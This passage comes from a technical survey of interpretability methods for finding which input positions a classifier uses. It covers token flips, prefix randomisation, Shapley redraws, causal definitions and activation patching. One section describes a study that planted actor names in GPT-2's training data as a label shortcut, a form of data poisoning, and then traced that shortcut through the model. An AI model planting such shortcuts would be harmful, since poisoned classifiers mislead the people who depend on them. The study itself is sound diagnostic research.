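| "Unknown word" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

For the instruction-following model, the mask token failed more often than deletion, although it was one of the two best methods for BERT. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured probability instead of accuracy, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense because mask tokens appeared throughout BERT's original training. A small bit classifier trained only on 0s and 1s has no trained embedding for a mask token, so its response to one depends on arbitrary starting weights.

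The low rates for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes in style. The model may process strange text well, or its probabilities may have become a poor way to detect such text.

For the instruction-following model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the importance methods, while rankings from the other replacements often disagreed. This supports using generated text with such models. However, the procedure doesn't estimate a change rate, because the editor's text is generated to change the label rather than drawn at random. The edits may also exploit a shortcut that rarely matters on ordinary inputs, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

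In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a more basic problem with realistic replacements. They studied a method that masks one word, uses BERT to generate likely replacements and averages the classifier's predictions over them. The word's importance is the difference between the original prediction and this average. If BERT gives the original word a probability close to 1, the average is almost the same as the original prediction, so the word's importance is near zero however much the classifier relies on it.

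In the phrase "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so it almost always replaced the word with itself. The measured importance of "hot" therefore stayed near zero, even after the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer three times. This problem is common, because BERT's first guess for a missing word was correct 49 to 65 per cent of the time on their three datasets. The bracket task is an extreme case. Every balanced string ends in a closing bracket, so a realistic redraw of the last token never changes it, and the change rate is 0 for every classifier.

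Pham and colleagues also question whether realistic text matters much when only one word is missing. Deleting a single word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, while removing about half the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacing many words with BERT's suggestions, instead of deleting them, slightly improved the explanations on tests that retrain the classifier, but did not make them agree better with the words people marked as important.

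On natural text, randomising the prefix is much more likely than flipping the final token to distort the result by giving the model unfamiliar input. In formal languages, the flip can also cause this problem, because changing a single token can make a valid string invalid.

The choice of replacement can change which explanation method ranks best. The BERT-based method was the best of four when the evaluation also used BERT to replace words, but the worst when the evaluation deleted them. Agreement between two tests that replace tokens in the same way is therefore weak confirmation.

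### Retraining without the information

An experimenter can train a new model on strange inputs instead of giving them to a model that is already trained. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) used this method in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* to find which parts of a long text help predict the next word. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on Wikipedia articles. One model saw the full context, another lacked the first 512 tokens, and others saw those tokens with some of the words shuffled or deleted.

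They compared the models' prediction losses:

share of information lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss without the context − loss with full context)

A value of 0 means that the alteration removed none of the usable information in the extra context, and a value of 1 means that it removed all of it. For the first 256 tokens after the altered passage, shuffling all the words in the passage removed 41 per cent of the usable information. Keeping only the nouns removed 20 per cent, and keeping only the nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent. For later tokens, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs slightly improved predictions, probably because it reduced overfitting.

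O'Connor and Andreas then applied the same alterations to a model that had not trained on them. Deleting words worsened its performance considerably, even where a retrained model had lost little or nothing. A model that is not retrained may depend on the usual arrangement of a text, even if a retrained one could learn to predict without it.

Retraining measures what a model could use, while the final-token flip and prefix randomisation measure what a particular model does use. For example, a classifier might read only the first bit of data in which the first two bits are always equal. If we remove the first bit and retrain, the new model can read the second bit and remain perfectly accurate. This shows that the first bit contains no unique information, but the original classifier still depends on it entirely. Madsen and colleagues object to retraining for this reason and because it takes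 a lot of compute.

Retraining can leak the correct label. If the experimenter chooses which tokens to remove by their importance for that label, the pattern of gaps may itself reveal the label. Removing everything before the last token avoids this problem, because the choice of positions is the same for every input. The accuracy of a new model trained on only the last token then measures how well that token can predict the correct label, regardless of what the original classifier did.

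### Independent or conditional redraws

For a frozen model, the experimenter has to decide whether the new tokens should fit the kept ones. The experimenter can sample new tokens without regard to the kept ones (an independent redraw) or sample only combinations that are plausible alongside them (a conditional redraw).

Suppose a classifier returns the first bit of its input. Each bit is 1 half the time, and the bits are independent except that the first and last agree in 90 per cent of real inputs. Flipping the last bit never changes the label. Redrawing the prefix independently of the last bit changes the label half the time. Redrawing the prefix from real inputs with the same last bit changes the label 18 per cent of the time, because the old and new first bits each independently match the last bit with probability 0.9, and so differ from each other with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

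If the first and last bits always agreed, the conditional rate would be 0, even though the classifier reads only the prefix. The conditional test doesn't require altered inputs, because each new string is a possible real input. It measures how consistently the classifier labels real inputs that share a last token.

The same choice has divided researchers who work on Shapley values, a way to split the credit for a prediction among the parts of an input. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that part becomes known, taken over every order in which the parts could become known. For a string that starts and ends with 1, the classifier above gives these values:

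| | Independent redraws | Conditional redraws |
|---|---|---|
| First bit, which the classifier reads | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Last bit, which it ignores | 0 | 0.2 |

With conditional redraws, the last bit gets credit because it helps predict the first bit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a medical model that uses body mass index but not weight. Weight still gets credit because it helps predict body mass index.

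Independent redraws avoid this but can create impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that when inputs are correlated, many of the redrawn combinations lie far from the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the resulting dispute over which kind of redraw to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent redraws for almost all purposes, because conditional ones confuse correlation with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional redraws for risk management, because independent ones can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated inputs.

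Some researchers consider it an advantage that an unused input can get credit, because they think an explanation should reveal indirect influence through correlated inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this view.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between independent and conditional redraws depends on the purpose. Independent redraws worked better for showing applicants what would change a model's prediction about them. For a sparse model of biological data, conditional redraws identified more of the inputs that truly mattered, but independent redraws identified more when the model spread its weights over correlated inputs.

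Independent redraws are the better choice for finding out which positions a small transformer uses, because the question is about the function that the model computes. However, they can reveal dependence that never matters in practice, as in the bracket example, so it helps to use conditional redraws as well. A high independent rate with a conditional rate near 0 means that the prefix can change the label, but the last token nearly determines it among real inputs.

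### Dependence under a stated distribution

A claim that the output depends on position i is therefore incomplete unless it describes the inputs. In the earlier example from junta testing, a function returns 1 if the first bit is 0 and otherwise returns the second bit, so its output depends on the second bit only when the first bit is 1.

| | Uniform strings | First bit always 0, other bits uniform |
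|---|---|---|
| Change rate when flipping the first bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change rate when flipping the second bit | 1/2 | 0 |

If the first bit is always 0, the output is always 1, so no position matters on the inputs that occur. Flipping the first bit still changes the output half the time, but only by creating strings that start with 1, which never occur. Both columns use the same function, which depends on both bits when all possible strings are considered.

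Distribution-free junta testing measures disagreement on inputs from an unknown source that the tester can sample, rather than weighting all strings equally. The tester may also run the function on any string it chooses, including strings the source never produces. The method of Chen and colleagues draws an input from the source, keeps the positions already known to matter and redraws the others uniformly. When it keeps only the last token, this is prefix randomisation starting from real inputs.

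Chen and colleagues prove that if every rule based on the last token alone disagrees with the model on at least a share ε of real inputs, then the change rate is at least ε/2. *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* raises this bound to ε with a short argument. When the same replacement prefix is attached to every last token, the model's answers depend only on the last token. They therefore form a last-token rule, which by assumption disagrees with the model on at least a share ε of real inputs. Since this holds for every replacement prefix, it also holds on average over random ones.

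A low change rate is therefore informative even if the random prefixes look nothing like real ones. If 300 trials, each starting from a fresh real input, produce no change, the earlier conclusion that some last-token rule nearly always matches the model holds for real inputs too. A high rate doesn't support the conclusion that no such rule exists for real inputs. For example, if a classifier reads the first bit, and the first and last bits always agree on real inputs, randomising the prefix changes the output half the time, even though "copy the last bit" always matches the classifier on those inputs.

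When the starting inputs are real, redrawing two sets of positions together can also change the label more often than the sum of their separate rates, so the earlier inequality no longer holds. *Near-Linear Regimes for One-Sided Distribution-Free Junta Testing* gives a counterexample for other distributions. If the first bit is 0, its function returns 0 when the second and third bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the only real input is 000, with output 1. Redrawing the second or third bit alone never changes the output, because the other bit is still 0. Redrawing both changes the output a quarter of the time.

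## Dependence that single interventions miss

Even if every altered string is an ordinary input, the label can stay the same when the model does use the altered positions. Both tests rely on the counterfactual account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's theory as the best-known version, in which one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Rerunning a classifier on an altered input checks directly for this kind of dependence.

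Lewis considered this kind of dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. The tests have the same limit, so an unchanged label is harder to interpret than a changed one.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) makes two objections to how researchers apply the counterfactual account to neural networks. The first is overdetermination. If several causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing only one at a time doesn't change the effect, so researchers miss all of them. The second is that dependence isn't always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller writes mainly about parts inside a network, such as neurons and attention heads, but overdetermination also affects tests on input tokens. The bit-string examples below are hand calculations for exact rules, not experiments on trained models.

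### When either of two tokens is enough

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if at least one of its last two bits is 1, and the input ends in 11. Flipping the last bit gives 10, and the answer is still "yes". Prefix randomisation keeps the final 1, so the answer is "yes" in every draw. Both tests have a change rate of 0 on this string, but setting the last two bits to 0 changes the answer to "no".

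More trials on the same string would not help. Averages over uniformly random strings reveal the dependence, with a flip rate of 1/2 and a prefix rate of 1/4, because they include strings with other endings. But if nearly all the inputs tested end in 11, both averages stay close to 0.

Overdetermination is common in formal-language tasks. Under the rule "accept only strings made entirely of 1s", a string with two or more 0s stays invalid whichever single bit we flip. A random forty-bit string has about twenty 0s, so flipping one bit almost never changes its label, even though the label depends on all forty positions.

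Mueller pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination among the components of large language models. Causes inside a network often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) has since reported strong redundancy in transformers trained to sort. Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 per cent, while removing them all at once lowered it by 43.8 per cent. The paper describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but it reaches that figure by dividing the joint loss by the average loss for one component. Dividing by the sum of the individual losses would be fairer.

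When causes add up, the logit difference can reveal what the label hides. Let s be the number of 1s among the last two bits, and let the score be s − 0.5. Flipping one bit of 11 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, although the label stays the same. But the score may level off once one cause is present, as in Mueller's example of two neurons that each drive a third close to its maximum. With a score of

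8 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) − 4

flipping one bit of 11 lowers the score only from 4.00 to 3.95, while flipping both lowers it to −3.95.

A classifier could also compute this rule by reading the last bit first and checking the bit before it only if the last one is 0. Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. As Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a model that records only the two throws and the broken bottle can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination. It also needs variables for whose rock hit. For a classifier, those variables would be hidden states, so changing only the inputs can't distinguish the two cases.

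### Joint flips can cancel out

Flipping both bits reveals the dependence in the previous example but not in parity. Each flip changes the parity label, so flipping the last two bits together always leaves it unchanged. An experimenter who tried only this joint flip would wrongly conclude that neither bit matters.

Redrawing the last two bits at random avoids the problem. Of the four equally likely results, one leaves both bits unchanged, two change exactly one bit, and one changes both, so the label changes half the time. For such a small block, trying all three alternatives to the original pair takes less computation. This determines whether the pair matters when the rest of the string is held fixed.

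### A last token that matters only after a marker

Suppose a classifier returns the last bit if the first five bits are all 1, and the sixth bit otherwise. The five 1s act as a marker that determines which bit is returned. On uniformly random strings the marker is present once in 32 times, so the flip rate is 3.1 per cent, while the prefix rate is just under 50 per cent. The last bit therefore appears to matter very little, even though it determines the label whenever the marker is present.

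Splitting the results by context reveals the pattern, since the flip rate is 100 per cent with the marker and 0 per cent without it. An experimenter who already suspects the marker matters can insert it, but otherwise it takes about 9,600 uniformly random strings to get 300 that contain it.

If the marker is unknown, the experimenter can compare the strings whose label changed with the others. In this example, all the changed strings start with five 1s. But in a small sample, some patterns will appear by chance. Testing 39 earlier positions at the 5 per cent significance level gives about two false positives on average, so a suspected marker needs a second test on new strings.

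Mueller recommends diverse data partly to make an explanation less likely to include components that matter for only a few inputs. This keeps the explanation short, but it can also leave out cases like the marker, which matter to someone asking whether a classifier ever uses its last token.

### Dependence along a chain

Mueller illustrates his second objection with an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

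The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, by Douglas Ehring. Someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame then ignites some nearby material. The ignition depends on the flame but not on the salts. L. A. Paul replies that the salts change the flame's colour, while the ignition depends on a different aspect of the flame, its contact with the material.

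In a transformer, the last token can change one part of a hidden state while the label depends on another part. So even if tests show that the last token affects a hidden state and that this state affects the label, flipping the token may not change the label.

Mueller suggests that dependence would carry along the chain if the middle step were the whole hidden state, since all the information passes through it. The fire example shows that this is not enough, because the salts can affect the nearby material only through the flame, yet its ignition doesn't depend on them. One set of conditions that Mueller takes from Halpern also requires the first variable to be able to produce every possible value of the middle one, but a single bit can produce only two of a hidden state's many possible values.

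Flipping the final token and randomising the prefix test the input's effect on the output directly, so their change rates don't depend on this kind of chain. The objection matters when someone tries to predict or explain a change rate by combining separate findings about the model's internal steps.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that calling a token "important" can mean that it is necessary or that it is sufficient. A token is necessary if changing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if keeping it preserves the prediction whatever the other tokens are. Flipping the final token tests whether that token is necessary given the current prefix, and randomising the prefix tests whether that token is sufficient.

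The rule "at least one of the last two bits is 1" can produce all four combinations of results, depending on the base string:

| Last two bits | Flip last bit | Randomise prefix | What the results show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | label changes | never changes | The last bit decides the label with this prefix, and a final 1 seems to be enough | Whether the prefix matters when the last bit is 0 |
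| 00 | label changes | changes in half the draws | The output depends on the last bit and on the prefix | Which prefix positions matter, and how they combine |
| 10 | no change | changes in half the draws | The output depends on the prefix | Whether the last bit matters with other prefixes |
| 11 | no change | never changes | The last bit is not necessary with this prefix | Whether the label is overdetermined or always the same |

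The results for 01 are the easiest to misread, because a classifier that copied the last bit would give the same ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter can flip the last bit to 0 and then randomise the prefix. Randomising the prefix now changes the label in half the draws, whereas it would never change the label from a classifier that copies the last bit.

If both tests change the label, as with 00, they can't distinguish rules such as parity and "first bit equals last". The results are least informative when neither test changes the label, as with 11. The next step is to change the last token and the prefix together.

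A token can also look sufficient because one label is very common. Suppose a classifier ignores the last token and answers "yes" on 90 per cent of strings. Randomising the prefix of a "yes" string then leaves the label unchanged in 90 per cent of draws.

Balkır and colleagues' formal definition avoids this by starting from inputs that have the other label and a different token in that position. It then measures how often inserting the token produces the label to be explained, which never happens in this example. A simpler check is to run the same random prefixes with the last token flipped. This doubles the number of runs but shows whether the last token makes any difference.

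Balkır and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency in six BERT classifiers, which are much larger than the models discussed here. Some of the classifiers detected hate speech, and others detected abusive language more generally. The researchers replaced words with text from a language model trained on neutral examples. Two of the abuse classifiers, trained on different datasets, had nearly the same average Shapley-based importance for the word "Muslims" in hateful test sentences, at 0.39 and 0.37. But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 and its necessity 0.65 in the first classifier, compared with 0.41 and 0.83 in the second. The first wrongly flagged 78 per cent of neutral or positive sentences that mentioned Muslims, and the second flagged 22 per cent. Measuring sufficiency therefore revealed a bias that was not visible in the single importance score.

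To save computing time, Balkır and colleagues changed several words at once and gave each trial a weight proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of words changed. This can detect overdetermination, but it can also give credit to words that do nothing. Consider two bits, 11, and count each set of changed bits once. If either bit is enough for a "yes", the last bit's necessity is

(1 × 0 + ½ × 1) / (1 + ½) = 1/3

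because changing it alone has no effect and changing both bits does. If the classifier simply copies the last bit, the *first* bit also gets a score of 1/3, although the classifier ignores it. So a joint test needs some way to remove tokens that changed along with the important ones but had no effect.

### Choosing where to start

One inexpensive remedy is to start from inputs with each label. Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as removing ones that are on. The same idea works for tokens, as three rules for the last two bits show:

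| Rule | From 11, flip one | From 11, flip both | From 00, flip one | From 00, flip both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits are 1 | changes | changes | no change | changes |
| At least one bit is 1 | no change | changes | changes | changes |
| Even number of 1s | changes | no change | changes | no change |

Single flips reveal the dependence in the first rule when they start from 11, and in the second when they start from 00. Under the all-1s rule, flipping each position of the accepted string, one at a time, reveals that the output depends on all forty. This approach requires an input with the other label, which may be hard to find if that label is rare. The result also describes dependence near that input, not near the original one.

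In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the two directions to find important connections inside GPT-2 small, a much larger model. They distinguish connections that are all needed, connections of which any one is enough, and connections whose effects add up. Searching in both directions avoids trying every combination. As expected, removing one of several interchangeable connections had little effect. This is weak confirmation, because they had classified these connections as interchangeable partly because the search by removal missed them. Parity doesn't fit any of the three types, since each bit matters in both directions but two flips cancel out.

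### Sweeps and greedy search

A single-position sweep flips each position in turn, which takes forty runs per base string of forty bits. It can show which prefix positions matter individually, but like the final-token flip, it misses dependence when the label is overdetermined.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing every combination. One version changes tokens one after another and keeps each change if the label stays the same. Starting from 11 with the rule "at least one bit is 1", changing the first bit leaves the label at "yes", and then changing the second turns it to "no". The search therefore marks only the second bit as relevant. In the opposite order, it would mark only the first. Chen and colleagues describe the same dependence on order in searches for connections inside a model.

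Flipping small groups of positions together is more thorough. Forty bits give 40 single flips, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so testing every group of up to three takes 10,700 runs per base string. This finds any overdetermined label that changes when three or fewer bits flip together. It would still miss the dependence in a string with twenty 0s under the all-1s rule, because the label changes only when all twenty flip.

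### Halpern's definition and the full search

Halpern gives a precise definition of the set of tokens that such a search should find. Applied to a classifier, a set of tokens is an "actual cause" of the label if it meets three conditions:

1. The tokens and the label are the ones that actually occurred.
2. The label changes if the tokens in the set change while some other variables, possibly none, stay at their actual values.
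3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition removes tokens that have no effect. Without it, as Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too. For the string 11 and the rule "at least one bit is 1", the two bits together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". If the rule requires both bits to be 1, each bit is a cause by itself. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) calls parts of causes "causes" as well, which hides this difference.

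The search over contingencies in the second condition tries different sets of variables to hold fixed. If the only variables are the label and input tokens that don't affect one another, holding other tokens fixed makes no difference, because they would not have changed. The search then finds the smallest sets of tokens that change the label when changed together. Holding variables fixed matters when the model also includes hidden states, or when the inputs affect one another, as they can in the causal models of *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026).

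Halpern and Judea Pearl's original definition also allows other variables to take values they didn't actually have. In the string 11, setting the second-last bit to 0 and then flipping the last bit changes the label, so each bit counts as a cause. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) defends this wider search because tests that keep other variables at their actual values can miss causes.

The wider search can also count a token as a cause when it had no effect on the actual label. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if at least two of its last three tokens are the same, and those tokens are a, b, b. The answer is "yes" because of the two b's. But if we change the middle token to a, the first token becomes decisive, so the original definition counts it as a cause. Halpern makes this point with a lamp that has three switches, and his modified definition excludes the first switch. The wider search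 is useful for finding positions that a classifier uses on at least one input, while the modified definition is better for explaining the label of one particular input.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Mueller considers it impractical to test every combination of components in a large network.

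For short bit strings, however, testing every combination is feasible. Flipping any set of bits produces another string of the same length, so running the classifier on all 2ⁿ strings covers every possible set of flips for every base string. Ten bits require 1,024 runs and twenty require about a million. At 10,000 runs per second, twenty bits would take less than two minutes, but forty would take about three and a half years. A larger vocabulary also increases the number of runs. With 50 possible tokens, even five-token inputs give 312.5 million strings.

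## Interventions on hidden states

Running a classifier on every possible string shows exactly which positions its output depends on, but not how information gets from those positions to the readout position. For example, two causal transformers with two layers can both compute "first bit equals last" without error, produce the label at the last bit, and still route the first bit differently. In model A, the last position attends directly to the first position in layer 2. In model B, position 2 copies the first bit in layer 1, and the last position reads that copy in layer 2. Both models give the same label for every final-token flip and every random prefix. An experimenter can distinguish them by replacing the hidden state at position 2 after layer 1 with the corresponding state from a string that has the opposite first bit, which changes model B's label but not model A's.

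A causal mask makes early tokens much harder to trace than the last one. In a model with eight positions and three layers, changing the first token can alter all 24 hidden states that the layers compute, while changing the last token can alter only the three at its own position. In each layer, information either stays where it is or moves to a later position, so there are 36 routes from the first token to the last position but only one from the last token. If an end symbol follows the last token and the model produces its label there, the last token has three routes, because its information can move to the end symbol in any of the three layers.

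### Prefix patching

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses activation patching to trace an early token through a long sequence. The models receive a list of actions that each rearrange three or five objects, and predict the current order after every action. For example, swapping the first two objects turns ABC into BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. With two objects, the task would be parity, where 1 means "swap" and 0 means "leave alone".

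Changing any single action changes the final order, because the later actions are reversible, so they can't turn two different orders into the same one. A perfect model therefore has a change rate of 100 per cent at every position. With three objects and uniformly random actions, randomising the prefix changes the final order five times out of six. These rates are the same for every correct procedure.

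The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 actions for each version of the task and used 90 per cent of them for training. In most experiments they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model that is far larger than the small classifiers discussed here. They then ran the following test, called prefix patching:

1. Run the model on a "clean" sequence and save its hidden states.
2. Change the first action to get a "corrupted" sequence that ends in a different order.
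3. Run the model on the corrupted sequence, but at one chosen layer overwrite the hidden states at all positions up to t with the saved clean ones.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves back towards the clean answer, and repeat this for other layers and other values of t.

The measure is the normalised logit difference. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Then

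NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

The logit difference (LD) is the clean answer's logit minus the corrupted answer's. Normalising it gives a scale on which 0 means that patching had no effect and 1 means that it fully restored the clean run's LD. If LD is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 after patching, the normalised value is (−1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.3. Patching has raised LD in this case, but the corrupted answer still has the higher logit. The measure compares only two answers, so it can't show whether a third has a higher logit than both.

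### Predicted patterns

Li and colleagues worked out what prefix patching should find for four possible procedures.

In the sequential procedure, each layer adds one action to a running result and passes that result one position to the right. A 12-layer model could process only about a dozen actions this way.

In the parallel procedure, the model combines all the actions in a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length. Such a procedure exists for three objects, but nobody has found one for five.

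The associative procedure combines neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. This works because grouping the actions differently doesn't change the result as long as they stay in order. The number of actions covered doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

For eight actions, the table shows how many positions, counting from the start, the experimenter must restore to recover the clean answer. The numbers are hand calculations for idealised versions of the procedures. The parallel version combines all the actions in layer 2.

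| Hidden states replaced after | Sequential | Parallel | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The fourth procedure, called parity-associative, uses the fact that every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps. The early layers compute in parallel whether the final order is even or odd, which for three objects narrows the six possible orders to three. The later layers then determine the exact order associatively.

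If the clean and corrupted sequences end in orders of the same parity, this procedure gives the associative pattern. If the parities differ, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers is too late to correct the parity, and only restoring the whole sequence fully restores the clean answer. Averaging over both kinds of pairs should give a region where patching restores the clean answer about halfway.

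### Patterns in trained models

The trained models showed either the associative pattern or the parity-associative pattern. Both patterns appeared with three objects and with five. Two models could show different patterns when their training differed only in the order of the data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel procedure.

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a hidden state. In the parity-associative models, probes could recover the parity of the final order from early layers. In the associative models, they could recover it only at the last layer or not at all. A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Patching tests whether it does. The two methods always put a model in the same group.

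GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative patterns, whether or not they were pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended towards the associative pattern if they were pretrained and the parity-associative pattern if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. These comparisons are weaker evidence about the models' internal procedures, because the researchers sorted the models by their errors on sequences of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without patching each one.

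Li and colleagues warn that the patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for the procedures. A missing pattern rules out the idealised procedure that predicts it, but a model that shows the pattern may still use another procedure that moves information in a similar way. In the associative models, for instance, the strongest attention connections formed a tree, as predicted, but with redundant and crossing branches.

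Prefix patching can't trace the last token because a causal mask prevents that token from affecting the earlier hidden states that the test overwrites. If the classifier has an end symbol, the experimenter can instead restore the hidden state at the last content token, one layer at a time. In the simplest case, this restores the clean label only at layers before the end symbol's position has received the token's information.

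Overwriting the readout position is rarely informative. When Li and colleagues erased the ends of sequences, they kept the last position because its hidden state holds everything accumulated so far, and overwriting it almost always destroys the prediction. In deeper layers, they could erase longer stretches just before that position without affecting the answer. They erased states by setting them to zero, which can cause the same problems as unfamiliar inputs.

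### Planted actor names

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a text classifier's training data and then follow it through the model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify short excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another actor's into some negative ones, altering about 0.3 per cent of the training set. They read the model's label at the last token of a fixed instruction that followed the review.

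They then tested the same reviews with different names. The table gives the average accuracy of four trained models.

| Test review | Name planted in positive reviews | Original name | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

This input test shows that the names affect the label. To find the path through the model that carries this effect, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that also controls which later parts of the model receive the replaced value. They compared positive reviews containing the "negative" name with copies containing a random name with the same number of tokens.

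A few attention heads in the last layers produced most of the direct effect on the label. They attended strongly to the name and added evidence for one label at the last position. The content they moved came mainly from feed-forward networks, especially the one in the first layer. So the evidence formed at the name's position and reached the last position late in the computation.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the complete input. Here "before" refers to position in the text, since a transformer processes all positions of a prompt together and the important heads are in the last layers. Because of the causal mask, the name's evidence for a label does not depend on the text that follows it, although the last position can combine that evidence with evidence from other words.

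To test the route, the researchers ran reviews with random names and patched in only the activations along the route from the "negative" name. On positive reviews, this lowered accuracy by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 19.5 when the name itself was in the text. On negative reviews, it raised accuracy by 11.4 points, compared with 16.6. The route therefore explains more than half of the name's effect. In another test, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points with the heads on and 6 with them off. Switching off the heads changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point.

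Eshuijs and colleagues also built a method that scores each position by how much label evidence these heads take from it. In the rating "4/10", the "10" got a higher score than the "4", because the rating is complete only at the "10". The score describes the hidden state at the "10", which also contains information about the "4". The researchers warn that a final full stop could get a high score only because its hidden state has accumulated information from the context. Changing the full stop in the input might then have no effect.

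### Editing tokens and replacing states

In their glossary, Dahiya and Blondin distinguish input token edits from residual-stream state replacements. An input token edit changes the text before the model runs. It tests whether the model is sensitive to the change, but doesn't identify where or how the model uses the information. A residual-stream state replacement leaves the text unchanged and overwrites the hidden state at one position in several layers. It can show that this position carries something important, but not which feature of the state matters.

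They applied both to sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, their model with 160 million parameters tends to prefer the repeated name, "John". At that stage, replacing the second "John" in the text with a third name raised the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by 0.83. On a separate set of prompts, the researchers left the text alone and replaced the hidden states at the second "John":

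| Replacement | Change early in training | Change after full training |
|---|---|---|
| States from a sentence with a different second name | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Random noise of the same size | +0.92 | −4.13 |

Noise had almost the same effect as a real name, so the effect came from disrupting the original state, not from the new name. Without the noise condition, an experimenter could easily have concluded that the model was using the new name.

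Replacing a state can also leave behind information that earlier layers have already passed to other positions. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote states in layers 3 to 5, but later positions could already have received information about "John" by then. Editing the input avoids this problem because the model computes every state from the edited text.

The difference between flipping the final token and replacing a hidden state matters most at the readout position. If the entire hidden state there is replaced after the last layer, any classifier outputs the label of the input that supplied the new state. This is true even of a classifier that ignores its last token, because the new state also contains information the position gathered from the prefix.

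Researchers can also remove just one feature from a hidden state. Singh (2026, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*) did this in a one-layer causal transformer that predicts which brackets can come next. Singh trained a linear probe to predict how many brackets of one type were still open, then removed the probe's main direction from the final hidden states. The share of sequences with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

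Singh passed the edited states only to the last linear step and did not rerun the transformer. The experiment therefore shows that this step uses the direction. It doesn't show how the model counts brackets or which positions supply the count. It would be surprising if the last step didn't use something like the count, since a closing bracket is valid only when a bracket of that type is open.

### Prefix evidence at the final position

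Interventions at the final position can also reveal how a model uses its prefix. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a fixed question. The model chose between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. The researchers defined the count effect as the change in the logit difference between the words when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

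They then searched for small sets of attention heads that were responsible for the effect and intervened only on what those heads added at the final position. One intervention set the heads' outputs to zero, and the other replaced them with their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs. Using both was important because setting outputs to zero can reduce an effect just by disrupting the model.

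| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Heads set to zero | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 90.6% |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 65.5% |
| Alternating, with the extra symbols at the end | 1.66 | 3 | 91.6% |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 86.6% |

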